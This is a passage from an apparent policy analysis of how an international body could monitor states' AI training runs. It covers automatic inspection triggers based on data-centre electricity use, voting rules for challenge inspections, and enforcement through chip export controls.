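A right to visit on suspicion has little effect if no government will use it. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, states tend not to request challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspect. Their automatic trigger is meant to solve this. If a data centre's electricity use or network traffic looked like an undeclared training run, the organisation would act without waiting for an accusation.

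The technology for this is at an early stage. The Lowy Institute cites early results suggesting that patterns of electricity use can help to distinguish training from other computing. Even with a good detector, false alarms could be a serious problem. If the network checked 100 data centres every week and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them each time, it would produce about 52 false alarms a year. After an alarm, the network should therefore first ask for an explanation and logs, and visit only if the response did not explain the data. States would also have to make sharing the electricity data compulsory, since a government with something to hide would not volunteer it.

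Under the MIRI treaty, the executive council must approve challenge inspections by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues rely partly on both countries having inspectors at known sites and being able to keep using their own intelligence services. That protects the two of them but does little for Malaysia or Brazil. The chemical weapons rule would suit a monitor better, because a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council votes to stop it.

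In 1996, a consensus requirement let a single state hold up the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty until Australia took the text directly to the UN General Assembly, according to the Lowy Institute. This produced a treaty without winning over every state it needed, and it has still not entered into force. An AI agreement would likewise gain little from inspection rules that the United States or China had not accepted.

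### What can the monitor do to a state that ignores it?

Belfield proposes to enforce the rules by restricting chip exports. Under a separate agreement, the countries that make advanced AI chips and the equipment for producing them would not export large quantities to any state that failed to meet the agency's standards. Only a few countries would have to take part, chiefly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Chips become outdated quickly, so a state could not avoid the penalty for long by stockpiling them.

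This would work best on countries that import chips and want to host large data centres. It would be much weaker against the United States, which is one of the suppliers and leads the existing export controls. China already faces those controls, so it has less to lose, but the prospect of having them relaxed could give it a reason to cooperate. Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies, without China, is the more likely outcome. The MIRI treaty needs both the United States and China from the start and relies on diplomacy, sanctions and, as a last resort, direct action to disrupt a dangerous project.

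The monitor could also refer a state to the Security Council, as the IAEA can. But the United States, China and Russia can each veto the Council's resolutions, so referral would do little to deter the countries with the most advanced models.

The only penalty the monitor could apply on its own is to stop relying on a state's auditors. The government would then have to admit foreign inspectors to its leading companies, and other states would learn why. A government that valued national audits because they kept its companies' secrets at home would have a strong reason to avoid this. If it refused to admit the inspectors, the other members would know, without needing a technical judgement, that they could no longer rely on its audits.
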